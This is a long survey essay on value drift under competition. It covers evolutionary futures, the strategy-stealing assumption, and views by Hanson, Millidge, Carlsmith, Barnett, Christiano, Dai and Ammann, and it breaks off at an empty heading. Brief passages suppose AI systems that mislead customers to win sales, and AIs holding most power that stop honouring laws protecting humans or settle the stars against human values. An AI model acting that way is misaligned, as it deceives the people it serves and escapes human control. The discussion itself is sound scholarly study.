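Assadi asks more generally about evolutionary futures, which are futures that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. It fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years foragers moved away, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than foragers. The definition leaves open whether the result is bad, and many people today would be sorry to lose the cities and libraries that farming made possible.

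Assadi describes three conditions, any of which might prevent such a future:

- A world government could forbid practices that give their users an advantage but have consequences nobody wants.
- Independent powers could agree to restrain themselves and then enforce the agreement. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them, and moved along by one place each day. They policed the system themselves.
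- Defence could become so much easier than attack that people could safely ignore their competitors. Foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not yet cross the ocean to reach them.

The second condition is less demanding than Bostrom's singleton, though a stable enough agreement might count as one by his definition. Agreements often fail because the parties cannot verify each other's strength or trust each other's promises. Assadi suggests that reliable lie detectors or robots that rival powers build together to enforce a treaty might help, but adds that technology might instead make deception easier.

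If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three of these conditions are absent, it is at least as likely as their joint absence. Someone might think there is a 70 per cent chance that no world government will exist, a 70 per cent chance that coordination will also fail in that case, and a 50 per cent chance that defence will have no strong advantage if both are absent. Multiplying these gives a lower bound of about 25 per cent. Assadi infers that only someone with very confident beliefs could dismiss the possibility. This is a little too strong, because any one of the conditions could prevent such a future. Anyone who was about 80 per cent sure of each, given that the earlier ones had failed, would get a lower bound of only about 1 per cent. The bound also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its machines for long enough.

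The danger may be hard to do anything about. Assadi notes that if competition shapes history more than decisions do, we should doubt that our decisions could stop it.

### Losses that agreement can prevent, and losses it cannot

Competition often leaves everyone worse off. Two countries may each build a thousand missiles because the other has done so, when both would rather have ten each and spend the savings on hospitals. Both would gain from an agreement if they could enforce it. Many of the losses people blame on competition are of this kind, so better ways to coordinate would do a lot of good.

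Agreement is less useful if some values give their holders a lasting advantage. The strategy-stealing assumption is that good values carry no built-in disadvantage, because agents who have them can copy any rival's methods. For example, an order of monks who want to fill the galaxy with monasteries and a tycoon who wants to fill it with casinos can build the same ships and mine the same asteroids. They need to differ only in what they eventually do with the stars they claim. If the monks start with half the resources, they should end up with roughly half the galaxy.

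The assumption can fail when a rival has power-maximizing values, which treat growth and control of resources as ends in themselves. Such a rival might burn almost everything in one solar system to reach the next a year sooner. Neither the monks nor the tycoon can copy this without destroying the places where they meant to build. They could agree with each other not to waste resources, but the rival would have no reason to join them, because it wants only to expand.

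Good agents may have other handicaps. They may refuse to lie or enslave people even when this would help them win. They may have to protect fragile biological humans, or stop to think about risks that their rivals ignore. Some bad ideas may also be more persuasive than good ones.

An aversion to suffering may be an especially large disadvantage in competition. Suppose each new settlement creates ten units of happiness and, unless somebody takes precautions, two units of suffering. Settlers who care only about happiness will build as fast as they can, while settlers who also mind suffering will slow down to reduce it. They could try to expand first and deal with suffering later. Settlers who love art can postpone it this way, but wars of expansion would cause suffering in the meantime, and any conscious minds the settlers created to do their work might suffer too. Selection might therefore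 weaken concern about suffering even if it left the desire for happiness intact. The strength of this effect is unclear because compassion may also help groups cooperate.

We can always invent values that would beat our own, but competition may never produce them. The danger also depends on whether physics favors defense or attack. If whoever reaches a solar system first can easily defend it, the monks can keep what they reach, and a power-maximizing rival can get ahead only by reaching other systems before them. If attack is easier, the monks may have to turn their monasteries into arsenals. They could avoid this by preventing power-maximizing agents from arising or growing strong, but that would require close control over what others create.

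### How bleak a world of power-maximizers would be

The fear is that endless competition would eliminate consciousness, joy and everything else that does not help an agent expand. The result could be worse than a world without consciousness if suffering proved useful for motivating workers.

Competition might also preserve some of what we value. Agents who want to control galaxies have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit intelligent opponents, so their world would contain a great deal of knowledge and skill. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, their world would also contain a great deal of consciousness. Competitors might keep changing their methods in response to one another, which would make their world more varied than a universe of paperclips.

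There is less reason to hope that competition would preserve beauty or kindness. A missile may be perfectly designed for its purpose without being beautiful, and agents who cooperate with their equals may still treat the weak badly. The closest comparison may be wild nature, which contains variety and ingenuity but also hunger and fear, and people disagree about whether it is good overall.

### Whether values and competition could come apart

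Competition may eventually stop shaping values. An agent who loves music and plans far enough ahead could work as hard as any rival for ten thousand years and start playing music only when it was safe. Assadi discusses groups that might do this if defence eventually became dominant. If everyone could be this patient, success in competition would no longer depend on what people ultimately cared about.

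The plan works only if the love of music survives ten thousand years of copying, learning and redesign. Technology might make this possible. Assadi notes that AI systems need not age or die, that error correction could preserve very detailed information about their goals, and that people might reset a system whose goals had drifted. Bostrom suggests a safety pact, in which you give someone you trust the power to reverse changes to your mind that your earlier self would not have approved of. An upload could give this power to a copy of itself.

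These precautions take time and resources, and agents who don't mind what their successors value can skip them. If careful agents grow at 2.9 per cent a year and careless ones at 3 per cent, careful agents who began with 99 per cent of all resources would hold half after about 4,600 years. But an agent whose descendants have nothing in common with it has not really spread its values, so competition may favour an intermediate level of stability, at which values keep changing slowly.

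If competitive success does stop depending on values, whoever is powerful at the time may permanently determine the future. If it still depends on them, nobody can preserve a set of values exactly, including fanatics. A machine built to make paperclips would have to protect its goal through every redesign, and it might lose to descendants that no longer cared about paperclips and simply spread. Competition would not necessarily erase the influence of early choices, though. Animals still carry traits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since.

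### The case that competition gave us our values

Beren Millidge challenged this view in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. If harsh competition destroys everything of value, Millidge argued, it is puzzling that we have any values, because our ancestors competed fiercely for billions of years and still evolved into creatures who love their friends.

Millidge begins with plankton, which live in a fairly uniform ocean and compete intensely, yet no single superior plankton has replaced all the others. When one type becomes common, other species gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Human feelings also have competitive uses. Friends help each other in trouble, curiosity leads animals to explore, and anger leads people to punish cheats. Millidge similarly explains abstract values such as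 honour and liberalism as ways for large groups to work together.

In this account, slack, meaning freedom from the pressure to perform well, lets values drift at random rather than protecting them, and most random changes produce strange results that nobody wants. Bostrom's eudaemonic agents need slack to dance, whereas Millidge attributes the capacity for friendship to having too little slack.

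Competition produces cooperative values only under certain conditions, including memory and repeated dealings. Suppose two traders each earn 3 points whenever both are honest. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns 5 points that time, but the partner never trusts them again and both earn 1 point at every later meeting. If there is a 90 per cent chance of another meeting after each one, an honest trader earns 30 points in total on average, and a cheat earns 14. If the chance is only 20 per cent, the honest trader earns 3.75 and the cheat 5.25.

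The agents also need roughly equal power. A trader who can take 4 points by force at every meeting has no reason to trade honestly for 3. Millidge adds that agents must be able to communicate and to gain from trade, and that they must not be too clever. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot calculate the consequences of every theft, and a mind that could might not need principles.

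Future minds may not meet these conditions. Millidge acknowledges that some may become far more powerful than others, that they may read one another's thoughts and so not need trust, and that they may merge instead of cooperating. They could still cooperate very well, perhaps better than we do, without having much that we would recognise as human values.

Readers of the published talk on Millidge's argument raised several objections. One argued that evolution could have solved the same problems with very different instincts, and that intelligent social animals might have feelings as unlike ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another pointed out that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only companies would be dead. A third distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from being friendly for personal advantage. This reader saw no value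 in the second kind of friendship, in which a person will betray an ally as soon as circumstances change.

The same reader thought that neither competition nor slack nor any other natural force systematically produces goodness. Millidge seems to have largely agreed, replying that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but that this depends on the circumstances. Millidge added that the resulting cooperation need not include humans. Another reader observed that humans cooperate with people of similar power and have treated other animals much worse.

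Bostrom accepts that evolution produced love and play, but doubts that they will remain useful. They evolved among creatures that could not copy themselves, rent one another's abilities or inspect one another's minds, and uploads could do all three. The history of our species is therefore weaker evidence against his view than it first appears.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also traces values to natural selection, but thinks that selection also produced selfishness and a desire for dominance. On this account, current AI systems have no such drives because people select them for usefulness, not for their ability to survive and reproduce. If that continues, artificial successors might lack the motives that make unchecked competition so dangerous. But some of the people selecting these systems are competing with one another. A firm whose AI never misleads customers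 may lose sales to a firm whose AI misleads them slightly, in which case the misleading AI is more useful to its owner.

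## The view that moderate drift is normal and should be accepted

Like Bostrom, Hanson expects competition to keep changing what our descendants want, but he thinks the result will probably be good enough. Replying to Scott Alexander, who fears that competition will eventually take away everything we value, Hanson imagines descendants who communicate by text so much that they stop talking aloud and mostly lose interest in music, though they still enjoy other arts. Hanson does not find this future terrible and certainly would not risk everything to prevent it.

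### Why Hanson would accept drift

Values have always changed, and Hanson thinks they change roughly in step with the rest of society. The pace of change rose sharply with farming and again with industry, and he thinks another such jump may come within a few centuries. People also live longer than they used to, so more of them will see changes large enough to upset them.

Whether this is bad news depends on how fast your concern for a future falls as its values move away from yours. Hanson concedes that if your concern falls steeply, the prospect is dire, especially since he sees no obvious limit to how far values can drift. He could understand someone in that position wanting a world government to stop the drift, though he considers this too hard and too dangerous for now. If your concern falls slowly, or you care little about the distant future, you can be fairly relaxed. So Hanson does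 not refute Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. He feels less at risk himself, and he doubts that people who feel more at risk could do much about drift today.

Hanson distrusts world government because he thinks competition between the largest groups has been the only robust remedy for societies that decay or destroy themselves. When a badly run company goes bankrupt, a better one takes its customers, but a world government would have no rival to replace it. It might also forbid people to settle distant stars where it could not control them. Hanson believes that animals with brains have, on average, had lives worth living through half a billion years of competition, but this won't reassure people who think wild animals mostly suffer.

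In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases three conversations in which Hanson defends his view. In the first, Hanson asks Katja Grace how narrowly she defines what she wants to preserve. A fan of one song might be content if people still liked hip hop, or any music at all, or just some difficult and expressive art. Hanson sees no principled place to stop broadening the category. Grace replies that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value. This seems right as far as it goes, since someone can be unsure whether she loves hip hop or music in general and still know that a world with neither would be a loss.

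Hanson's tolerance has a limit. In the second conversation, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks how bad a future with AI would have to be before Hanson wished nobody had built it. Hanson answers that it would have to be worse than humanity living for some further period and then dying out. Vast uniformity would disappoint him, because most of the universe already looks like that and he hopes for something more complex. So even Hanson would consider a universe of paperclips a failure, but he thinks no plausible competition would produce one.

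### Whether AI is a special case

Hanson sees little reason for people who fear drift to focus on AI. Human cultures already differ enormously in what they value, and genetic engineering and changes to uploaded brains could widen the range. AI might even slow some kinds of drift. Engineers could keep an AI's values in a small, well-protected module with several backup copies, so that experience and fashion wouldn't alter them. The population's values could still change, because some AIs would outcompete others.

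In *AI is Acceleration* (2026), Hanson argues that most worries about AI are really worries about the future, which AI may bring sooner. He says descendants have always changed their values despite their elders' disapproval, and have eventually become strong enough to win most conflicts with their elders. He expects the same of AIs, and says their human ancestors would need unprecedented powers to prevent it.

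Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, makes a similar objection to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In his summary, they argue that we can infer little from a mind's training about what it will want once it is far more powerful, so future AIs will want strange things and kill us to get them. Hanson says the same reasoning would apply to any descendants changed by selection or training. We cannot predict in detail what people will want in five hundred years, and they will be much more powerful than we are. He also doubts that we can infer nothing from training about later goals, or that people will lose all influence over AIs early on, since people might go on rewarding good behaviour for a long time.

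One reply is that AIs would change faster. Hanson answers that human culture changes quickly too, and he sees no reason to care about clock time rather than how much the creatures involved experience. An upload that ran a thousand times faster than a brain could live through a century in about five weeks. To the uploads this change might feel slow and careful, but a biological person who went away for the summer would come back to a different civilisation. In the third of Lantz's conversations, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds abrupt change more worrying, partly because it gives people less chance to influence whatever replaces them. But slow change can still add up to a large change. If each generation kept 99 per cent of its parents' values, about 37 per cent would remain after a hundred generations and less than 1 per cent after five hundred.

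Matthew Barnett takes the comparison further in the forum thread *Saying the quiet part out loud*, describing misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not share our values, as one instance of a value drift that will probably happen anyway. Even if people give the first very capable AIs the right values, later generations may move away from them, and something that does not share our values will eventually settle the stars. Preventing misalignment would then only postpone the loss. It might still be worth doing, but not for the sake of the 10⁵⁰ future lives that some people think are at stake.

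Ben Pace replies with the example of a ten-year-old girl who sees a car coming towards her. He thinks it would be odd to tell her that her life is not at stake because she will be a different person in twenty years anyway. Pace also thinks that people who want new things as they grow richer are very unlike an alien mind that overthrows us, which he expects to leave a world worth almost nothing to us. Barnett answers that drift includes much more than cultural change and could bring equally dramatic shifts later. He thinks a better comparison is a woman of ninety, who will probably die within a few years even if the car misses her.

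The woman's age in this comparison stands for the chance that a good future would last if we got through the first danger. Barnett's conclusion holds only if that chance is extremely small. Even at 1 per cent, getting through the first danger would save 10⁴⁸ lives on average.

### The charge of tribalism

Hanson suspects that people who fear artificial successors much more than human ones are treating AIs as an enemy tribe. Carlsmith thinks this criticism would be fair if AIs were no more likely than future humans to kill people or create a worthless world. But most of the people Hanson has in mind do not care whether a mind runs on silicon, and it is reasonable to fear a neighbour for being different if the difference is that he likes murder. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson does not argue enough for his claim that AIs will resemble us. An AI can do a human job well without having human values,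 just as a spy can be an excellent clerk without being loyal to his employer.

Carlsmith gives more weight to the claim that future humans may be very unlike us. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not make us more like them. Carlsmith calls this a poor test, because almost any creature, including one that wants to maximise suffering, is glad that nobody gave it different values. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad if they thought about it for long enough. Aristotle, for example, might come to see that he was wrong to defend slavery.

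Hanson cannot easily use this answer, because he thinks reasoning has played only a small part in changing values. If the Greeks would still be horrified by us after careful thought, our descendants may well horrify us too. This seems to give anyone who wants the future to be good a reason to influence the values of human descendants as well, rather than to relax about AIs. Carlsmith is uncomfortable with that conclusion and thinks Hanson is right to draw attention to the discomfort.

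### Law instead of shared values

Hanson once asked his students what sort of robots they would like to live with. Most wanted robots that were short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop around the same time, two dozen experts were happy to have very capable robots but mostly agreed that giving them the right values was very important. Hanson thought both groups were focusing on the wrong thing.

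If you had to move abroad, you would want neighbours you liked, cheap goods, a use for your skills, and some assurance that nobody would rob or kill you. You would not look for a country full of sickly people, and you probably would not choose one by its answers to a survey of values. If you were retiring, your skills would matter less and the safety of your savings more. Hanson thinks that living among machines far more capable than us would be like retiring abroad. We would have little to sell them, but if they respected our property we could live comfortably and watch whatever strange world they built. He therefore cares more about a good shared law than about shared values, especially if the machines use the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

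Grace agrees that some differences in values are harmless, such as when you like croquet and your neighbour likes chess. But people who want AIs to share our values usually mean something stronger, that the AIs should want us to flourish. Grace thinks this would in principle be far better than trade. She compares what we gain from trading with the world economy to what we would gain if its main goal were to please us.

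In practice, though, Grace also expects law to matter more than values, because it is hard to check the values of a mind smarter than your own. Companies pose the same problem today. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a factory gave its workers their toilet breaks, but can hardly tell whether its policy was the best one by everybody's values. Most people will also have to trust AIs that somebody else built, so they need promises simple enough to verify. Grace makes an exception for an AI that suddenly becomes powerful enough to control everything, because its values would matter most if nobody could enforce a law against it.

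Aaronson worries that law may not last if values are bad enough. A Jewish family thinking of moving to Europe in the 1930s might have found a country with acceptable laws, but would have been wise to look at its culture too. Hanson replies that large companies serve us because of competition and law, whatever they value. Aaronson points out that courts can hold the people in a company responsible, and Hanson thinks they could find ways to hold AIs responsible too. Carlsmith doubts that laws protecting humans would still bind AIs that held most of the military and economic power.

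A reader of Carlsmith's essay gives Hanson some support by suggesting that AIs may have no more reason to unite against humans than clever people have to unite against everyone else. If AIs are divided, each may want reliable courts to protect it from the others. But Hanson's proposal depends on the law continuing to protect humans too, and AIs might exclude us from that protection. European settlers in North America had courts and property law, and still took land from the people who already lived there.

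### When humans own little of what is new

Even perfectly enforced law protects only what people own. If machines reinvested everything they earned while humans spent part of their income, humans could end up like Bostrom's eudaemonic agents under free growth, far richer than they began but with a tiny share of total wealth. The machines would decide what to do with the rest, without having stolen anything.

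Barnett describes a similar possibility in which humans survive as a tiny pocket of a cosmic civilisation. This would satisfy retirees who mainly wanted a safe and comfortable life, but people who wanted the galaxy to contain friendship and music would have to ask what the machines were doing with it. The comparison with retirement works less well for them, because someone who retires abroad does not usually expect the local people to determine the value of the whole future.

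In Lantz's account, Hanson answers that the machines may carry on much of what we care about. He expects them to inherit our arguments about Plato and Aristotle and to feel strongly about them. If so, a universe that belongs almost entirely to machines could still contain much of our legacy. But this is a prediction about what the machines will value, and law was supposed to make that question less important.

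### Drift that a culture cannot survive

Hanson's more recent writing is much less relaxed. He now worries about cultural drift. On The Jim Rutt Show, he defines this as any change in values except those that follow an evolved programme, as when people behave differently in a crowd, and those that spread because they help a culture succeed. A population might like the changes that remain, but it has no particular reason to expect them to help it survive.

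In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, a podcast episode hosted by Ivan, Hanson compares a culture to a car that has to stay on a winding road. The driver can manage if the car is slow, the road is fairly straight and the steering responds. He thinks four conditions kept human cultures on the road until about 1700, and that all four have since worsened.

| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
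|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, with one shared elite culture above them |
| Selection | War, famine and disease often destroyed cultures with harmful customs | Wealth, health and peace keep such cultures alive for longer |
| Change in surroundings | The world economy doubled in about 1,000 years | It doubles in less than 20 years |
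| Change within cultures | Most people tried to keep their customs | Activists, often young, try to change them |

A village in 1700 that adopted a disastrous rule about marriage might disappear within a few generations, and its neighbours would take over its fields. If most of the world adopts a disastrous rule today, few neighbours will have a different one, and people may not notice the harm for a century. Hanson thinks businesses still improve quickly because competition removes bad ones, but he worries about customs that people cannot easily vary alone, such as marriage, parenting and government.

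Low birth rates are his main example. He expects world population to peak and fall, the economy to shrink, and innovation to nearly stop. Other cultures would then replace ours, as Christians replaced pagans in the Roman Empire. He suggests the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) as possible replacements, because both groups double about every twenty years. At that rate, today's 400,000 or so Amish would grow to about 410 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three, if they kept their customs and found enough land.

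Ivan at first thought this did not sound so bad compared with human extinction. Hanson replies that these groups keep their promises and help their neighbours, but lack the open intellectual inquiry he values most. Democracy and gender equality might disappear too. If people left memory sticks around the world to preserve modern songs, the new majority might regard the sticks as satanic and destroy them.

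In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Ivan also doubts that innovation would stop. Hanson relies partly on a growth model by the economist Charles Jones, who says that its results are not a forecast. Universities and research institutes may let a smaller population keep making discoveries, and AI could do much of the research. Hanson accepts that sufficiently cheap human-level AI would keep the economy growing, but Ivan thinks Hanson is too pessimistic about when it will arrive. These doubts do not refute a less severe version of Hanson's argument, that a culture can harm itself for a long time without its members noticing, even if it does not collapse.

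### Whether Hanson can hold both views

Ivan asks Hanson why he welcomes artificial descendants but fears cultural drift. Hanson says his first priority is for civilisation to have descendants at all. After that, he thinks people should pick the few things they care about most and try to pass them on, along with whatever helps a culture survive. He does not think anyone can preserve everything, and he would not want to.

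Hanson's two views are more compatible than they first appear. He was always more willing to accept change because competition tested the results, and he already worried that a world government might decay with no rival to replace it. A single world culture might decay in the same way, even without a world government. On this reading, Hanson still accepts descendants very different from us, as long as their way of life can last.

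But lasting is a poor measure of whether a future is good. Bostrom's joyless workers could last a million years, while a happy community of celibate monks would die out without converts. One remedy Hanson mentions, though not his favourite, is to let companies raise children for profit and sell them at eighteen. This might well raise the birth rate, but most people would consider it a worse change in values than the one it was meant to fix. Hanson can reply that a population must survive to keep its values, but this makes survival necessary for a good future, not sufficient.

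Hanson's attitude to intervention has changed more clearly. He once listed drift among the facts of life that we may regret but cannot change. In *The End of Culture* (2026), he proposes that people learn to manage cultures, adopt more competent forms of government, and care more about whether their culture can last. The third step is itself a deliberate change in values. Hanson suggests that people who could not care about this directly might adopt a goal that a collapse would delay, such as having a million people live in space. Ivan suspects that it is circular to want to save parts of our culture from natural selection when resistance to selection is supposedly what is destroying it. Hanson would avoid this problem by saving only a few parts and giving up others that make the culture less likely to survive.

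AI might make this easier. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* (2026), Hanson is a little more hopeful because people seem more willing to let markets shape AIs than to let them shape families. Competition among AIs could then produce cultures that last. He thinks people might prevent this by loving AIs so much that they shield them from the market, or by hating them too much. He had also warned Ivan that AIs could suffer from cultural drift too, and that AIs forced to share human culture exactly would decline along with it.

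Lantz suggests that Hanson and the people who fear AI may both be worried about dead ends, which values can drift into but not out of. One dead end for Hanson is a world government that keeps humanity in the solar system for ever, slowly decaying. He doesn't see cultural decline as a dead end, because he expects the next civilisation to grow rich and face the same problem, and this cycle may repeat several times until somebody solves it. Open inquiry, for example, might vanish for centuries and then return.

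## The view that the way values change matters more than the distance

Suppose nearly everyone on two islands eats meat today, and in a hundred years everyone on both islands thinks eating meat is wrong. On the first island, people visited farms, argued for decades, tried other food, and sometimes went back to their old opinions. On the second, a soya company bought all the newspapers and schools and hid anything that might have raised doubts. The two populations end up with the same values, equally far from their great-grandparents', but many people would call the first change progress and the second a loss.

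On this view, even a very large change in values can be an improvement if people endorse it on informed reflection. A small change can still be a loss if somebody engineered it. If the company had only made the islanders slightly more loyal to its brand, few of them would have approved of the change had they known how it came about.

One reason to care about the process is that manipulation wrongs people even when it leaves them with good values. Another is that the process is evidence about the result. The company could have used the same methods to promote beef, so its success is not evidence about whether eating meat is wrong. Visits to farms would probably have had a different effect if the animals had been thriving. People on the first island can also keep correcting their views in the same way, while opinion on the second depends on whoever buys the newspapers next.

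Selection can produce the same result without any manipulation. On a third island, a disease carried by meat might kill most meat-eaters before they had children. No survivor would have changed their mind. But the disease would have spared vegetarians whether or not they were right, so the survivors would have no more reason to trust their values than if the company's campaign had produced them.

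### Whether there are true values to lose

In a 2018 debate with Wei Dai about how to describe the problem, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that society's values will evolve and that we have preferences about how they evolve. Dai objected that this seems to assume there are no moral facts. Many mathematicians would reject a similar description of their work, because they want their beliefs about mathematics to be true, and their preferences about how those beliefs evolve are only guesses about how to reach the truth. If there are also true values, a society's values could change exactly as it wished and still go wrong. Dai therefore preferred to talk about preventing the corruption of values.

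Dai also thought the choice of description affects how much seems to be at stake. If people have true values and the universe ends up serving different ones, they have lost a great deal. If they only have preferences about how their values evolve, the final values are at least still theirs, so they have not lost everything.

Suppose a society's descendants come to enjoy watching animals fight to the death. If animal suffering is objectively bad, every fight adds to the loss, even if the audience approves. If the standard is what the ancestors would want on reflection, the size of the loss depends on what they would conclude. If the standard is whatever people want at the time, the change is not a loss.

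Christiano did not accept that his description made the problem easier or less serious. He pointed out that he could be wrong about how he wanted his values to change, just as he could be wrong about what he wanted a robot to do, because either might depend on facts he did not know. A person could also prefer that their values converge on the moral truth, if there is one. Christiano thought moral facts might even make the problem easier, since people could check their changing values against them.

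Dai replied with the case of a user who asks an AI to help him find his true values by a particular method, such as spending ten years with a guru. Dai argued that the AI can warn him that the method will lead him away from the truth if there are moral facts, but otherwise can only check whether he really wants to do this. Christiano thought an AI could have a reason to warn him in either case, because we would normally say a helper had made a mistake if it failed to mention something that would completely change the user's mind.

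So neither of them takes people's present wishes as the final standard, and both could condemn the soya company. They disagree about a population that reflects as well as anyone could, approves of its new values, and is still mistaken, because only someone who believes in moral facts can call this a loss.

Christiano avoided the word "corruption" because it suggests a sharper line between good and bad changes than anyone can draw, and because people tend to hear it as a demand that values stay fixed. Dai conceded this but noted that "drift" has a similar problem.

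### Tests for a legitimate change

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts on how AI may alter what people value, Nora Ammann tries to judge changes in values without first settling what is good. Ammann finds it confusing to ask whether such a change is good in itself, because the standard for judging it changes along with the values. We can still ask whether the change is legitimate. Political philosophers call institutions legitimate when they follow acceptable procedures, and Ammann similarly applies the word to how a change comes about.

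Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something. He goes to concerts for several weeks, listens carefully, and gradually comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Ammann thinks most people would object to what happened to Elsa but not to what happened to Daniel, although both end up loving jazz and nobody thinks that is immoral.

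Ammann proposes testing a value change by how far the person directed it and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel passes both tests. He also had what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, a partial grasp of a value that one can't yet fully appreciate. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first meeting, but the cult then took away her ability to turn back.

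In a harder case, a website keeps recommending jazz videos to Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz within weeks. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company designed its recommendations largely to make money, and such websites can be addictive. Ammann thinks the change is partly legitimate and partly not.

These tests would rule out some changes that many people would welcome. Ammann accepts that they would generally forbid pressing a button that magically turned everyone against war. A reader suggests that some changes in values may be like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. For example, a gambler might enter a clinic and ask the staff not to let him leave for a month, however much he begs. The reader thinks such a change could be acceptable if both the person's present self and their idealised self would endorse it. Ammann sees the appeal of this but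 doubts that everyone has a single idealised self or that we could find out what it would accept. Giving up the tests might also lead to much worse outcomes than missing a few good changes.

The tests are harder to apply to a whole population. If large shifts in values come mostly from new generations replacing old ones, as Vaisey and Kiley's results suggest, then the people with the new values never changed their minds. No child directs their own upbringing, so by a strict standard everyone's values are illegitimate. Ammann plans to examine parenting and education in later work. A weaker test might be whether children can question what they learned once they grow up. Most families would pass this test, unlike Elsa's cult.

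In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes to people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An AI that protected Daniel from every new influence would never manipulate him, but it would also keep him from learning to love jazz.

### Changes that people approve one step at a time

A series of approved changes can end somewhere that nobody at the start would have approved. Suppose we could place values on a scale from 0 to 100, and each generation would, on reflection, endorse a move of at most 10 points. Over ten generations, the population could move from one end to the other with every generation approving of its children's values, even though the first generation would be appalled by the values of the last.

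An endorsed change needs the approval of those who undergo it or of their predecessors, and in this case the two groups disagree. If the first generation has a veto, it can block any change its members could not have understood, even after they have died. If only the generation making each change has to approve, there is no limit to where the population's values may end up.

We could instead ask whether the first generation would approve of the final values after following every step and the reasons for it. A student who finds the last theorem in a textbook absurd may accept it after working through the proofs. The first generation might likewise come to accept changes that corrected mistakes, but would probably stop agreeing at some point if the changes were a series of fashions. Following the steps might also change the first generation's own values, though, and their approval would then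 be weaker evidence that the changes were corrections.

Helpful AI could make this problem worse. An AI that gives people what they want will also influence what they come to want, through its conversations with them and the technology it provides. One writer compares this to a self-driving car that steers by a weathervane on its own bonnet. People might agree to each change in their values without anyone having chosen where those changes lead.

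### Keeping competition away from deliberation

Christiano later proposed protecting the process by separating deliberation from competition. He uses "deliberation" to mean how people work out what they want and become who they want to be. Competition pushes people towards whatever habits and beliefs help them win. If Alice and Bob spend thirty years fighting over money and territory, the fight will change them both, and they may never go back to asking what they wanted the money for.

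Alice and Bob could agree to stop competing until they have finished thinking. This would be very hard, because they would have to give up both fighting and any economic development that might later put one of them ahead. Christiano suggests that they could instead let AI systems that share their aims compete for them. The systems would earn money, fight if necessary, and keep Alice and Bob safe while the two lived fairly ordinary lives and thought at their own pace. Once they had decided what they wanted, they would tell the systems how to use the resources gained. This relies on something like the strategy-stealing assumption, since the systems must be able to keep up with rivals whatever Alice and Bob eventually choose.

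Christiano doesn't expect the separation to be complete. People need to talk to one another to deliberate, and any conversation is also an opportunity to manipulate. Agreement may also come too late. While neither knows who will end up stronger, Alice and Bob might both happily promise to treat the weaker one well. But if they think slowly while their AI systems compete quickly, one of them may be far ahead before they have agreed on anything, and will then have less reason to make the promise.

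Dai worries mainly that people may reason well only because competition forces them to. On this account, the European Enlightenment's habits of thought spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or raise their living standards. Dai also suggests that people hold beliefs partly for show, so standards of reasoning may drift at random, as fashions do. In the past, groups that happened to find good standards gained influence over the rest. If AI systems did all the competing, bad standards might put nobody at a disadvantage. People might also lose much of their motive to argue well, since many of them argue partly to win status, allies and careers.

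Christiano agrees that competition provides a useful check and that losing it is frightening. He thinks careful people could replace some of that check by looking for choices that would make them lose in open competition, then asking whether they still endorsed those choices. Countries could also keep competing to be good places to live without fighting wars. He sees little historical evidence that societies with secure property and comfortable lives get permanently worse at reasoning. Dai can't offer direct evidence of permanent decline either, but points to recent examples of decline on both sides of American politics.

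They also gave rough estimates of how much of the future's potential value people will lose by deliberating badly. Dai said it could easily be more than half. Christiano guessed 10 per cent from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 per cent from mistakes that are harder to avoid. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little about the second. After alignment, one of his largest concerns about AI was that people would use it to lock in a poor view. He favoured restrictions on some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible.

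### Procedures for reflection

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew far more and could think for far longer, and act on that instead of what they want now. A post co-written by crazy88 compares this to ideal advisor theories in moral philosophy, according to which something is good for you if a fully informed version of you would recommend it.

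In the long reflection, living people would do the thinking themselves. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) repeats the Global Priorities Institute's definition of it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value. In the philosopher Toby Ord's account, humanity would first reduce the risk of existential catastrophe to a low level and keep it there, then reflect, and only afterwards take bold, irreversible steps such as redesigning human biology. People would not need to settle every question first, but they would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aims.

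Waiting might lose surprisingly little of the future's value. Christiano estimates that each year of delay in settling space loses about a billionth of it. At that rate, ten thousand years of reflection would lose a thousandth of one per cent, and even a small improvement in what people chose would justify the delay.

Hanson replies in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* that waiting would itself change people's values. Many small choices people make today point in the same direction, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing this for centuries would require something close to a world government. People would grow used to a static society devoted to discussing values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If a small group could veto any proposal to end the reflection, it might never end. Stocker similarly asks in *Reflecting on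 the Long Reflection* why people who had managed ten thousand years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restrictions on physical progress might weaken people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. This resembles Dai's worry about life without competition. Both suggest that people reason best when mistakes have consequences, but a society could allow many reversible experiments while forbidding a few permanent ones.

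### Whose reflection counts

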